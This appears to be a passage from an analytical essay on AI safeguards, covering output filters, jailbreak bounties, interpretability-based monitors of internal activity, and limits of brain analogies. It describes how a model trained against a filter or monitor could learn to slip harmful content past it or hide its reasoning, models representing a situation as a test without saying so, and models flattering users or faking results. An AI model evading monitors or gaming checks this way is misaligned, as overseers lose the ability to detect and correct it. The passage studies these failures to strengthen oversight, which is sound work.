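A filter is a separate classifier that checks a model's output and blocks what it labels dangerous. It resembles the popular idea of self-control, in which one part of the brain proposes an action and another vetoes it. *Alignment as Neural Integration* criticizes this arrangement because the brain's values help form a plan before there is anything to veto.

A safeguard can benefit, though, from being separate from the model it checks. Training that teaches a language model to flatter or cheat does not change a separately trained classifier used as a filter. In the brain, reward learning shapes both habits and prefrontal control, so in this respect a filter is promising because it differs from the brain. The advantage would shrink if developers also rewarded the model for passing the filter, because the model would then learn to write whatever the filter let through,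 which could include harmful text in a form the filter missed.

A filter's signal still depends on text that the model or its user can influence, so Anthropic tests its filters by attacking them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company pays outsiders to find jailbreaks and set a goal of building an internal method that finds them at least as well as all the hundreds of participants combined. It compared an automated system with the results of bounties for jailbreaking its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026, and declared the goal complete in October.

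This is a better test than a fixed set of harmful prompts, because attackers can adapt to the filter. But although it shows that Anthropic became better at finding weaknesses, many could remain. The test also concerns people who misuse a model. A filter for information about biological weapons would not detect that a model had flattered a user or faked a test result, so it restrains some harmful outputs but not reward-seeking in general.

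### Monitors of internal activity

A monitor can also look inside the model. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic thinks this is becoming urgent. Until now, developers have been able to learn a lot from a model's written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

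*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. One copy of a language model describes a piece of internal activity in words, and a second copy reconstructs the activity from the description. The two are trained together, based on how close the reconstruction is. During safety checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

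The signal is independent of the task reward, but the describer begins as a copy of the model it describes, so the two may share weaknesses. Accurate reconstruction is also only a proxy for an honest description, because a description could mislead a human reader and still contain clues that the second copy had learned to use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not directly reward faithful explanations. But they found that the explanations became more informative during training in three models, and they confirmed their case studies with other methods.

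Simpler monitors track individual neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen without labeled examples generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The same study tested methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which a test of the model's answers alone could easily miss.

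A model can influence a monitor without intending to deceive it. If developers penalized every harmful thought that a monitor detected, the model might stop having such thoughts, or it might represent them in a way that the monitor could not read. Either change would avoid the penalty, and the penalty alone would not favor the first over the second. A monitor is therefore more trustworthy when developers do not train the model against it.

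Lindsey writes that the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors of internal activity. The UK AI Security Institute's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) is cautious about monitoring in general, describing many techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. It warns that some of the most useful techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

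An imperfect monitor can still be useful alongside other layers, but less so if they fail in the same cases. Suppose a filter and a monitor each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of harmful actions will get past both. If they miss the same actions, 10% will still get past, and the monitor will have added nothing. Even a good monitor may also raise many false alarms. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will raise about 110 false alarms for every harmful action it catches.

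### Evidence from the brain and evidence from engineering

Mathematics and experiments on AI systems revealed the strengths and weaknesses of these layers. Metoyer could not have predicted from neuroscience that a price of 0.01 would fail and a price of 0.1 would succeed. Metoyer's own expectations were also unreliable, since 9 of the 23 hypotheses in the study failed. This supports the view that the brain can be a source of ideas for control layers, but that only engineering evidence can justify using them.

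AI developers have been moving toward this standard for other reasons. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes giving up on fully reverse-engineering models. The team now tries to solve practical problems and measures its progress with experiments. Anthropic's team made a similar change in 2026.

Minai would object that such experiments are a poor guide to more advanced AI. They can test only for failures that someone has thought of, and a system smarter than people may fail in other ways. People and animals are the only examples of general intelligence he recognizes, so he thinks we should base our expectations about AI more on them.

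Minai has a point about testing, but his own proposal has the same weakness, because developers would have to choose an AI system's innate limits in advance and anticipate what those limits should prevent. The evidence from people also comes from a situation in which everyone has roughly similar abilities and can help enforce the rules, so it shows little about what would restrain a mind much more capable than those around it. Minai concedes that people may be no more able to constrain such a system than chimpanzees are to constrain people.

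Biology can still help researchers decide what to test. For example, Minai and *Alignment as Neural Integration* predict that values will last better if a system learns them early. Researchers could train two models on the same material, spreading the ethical examples throughout training for one and placing them only at the end for the other. They could then compare how often each model cheats when cheating is rewarded. If the first model cheated less, developers would have a reason to change their training methods, whether or not children learn values in the same way.
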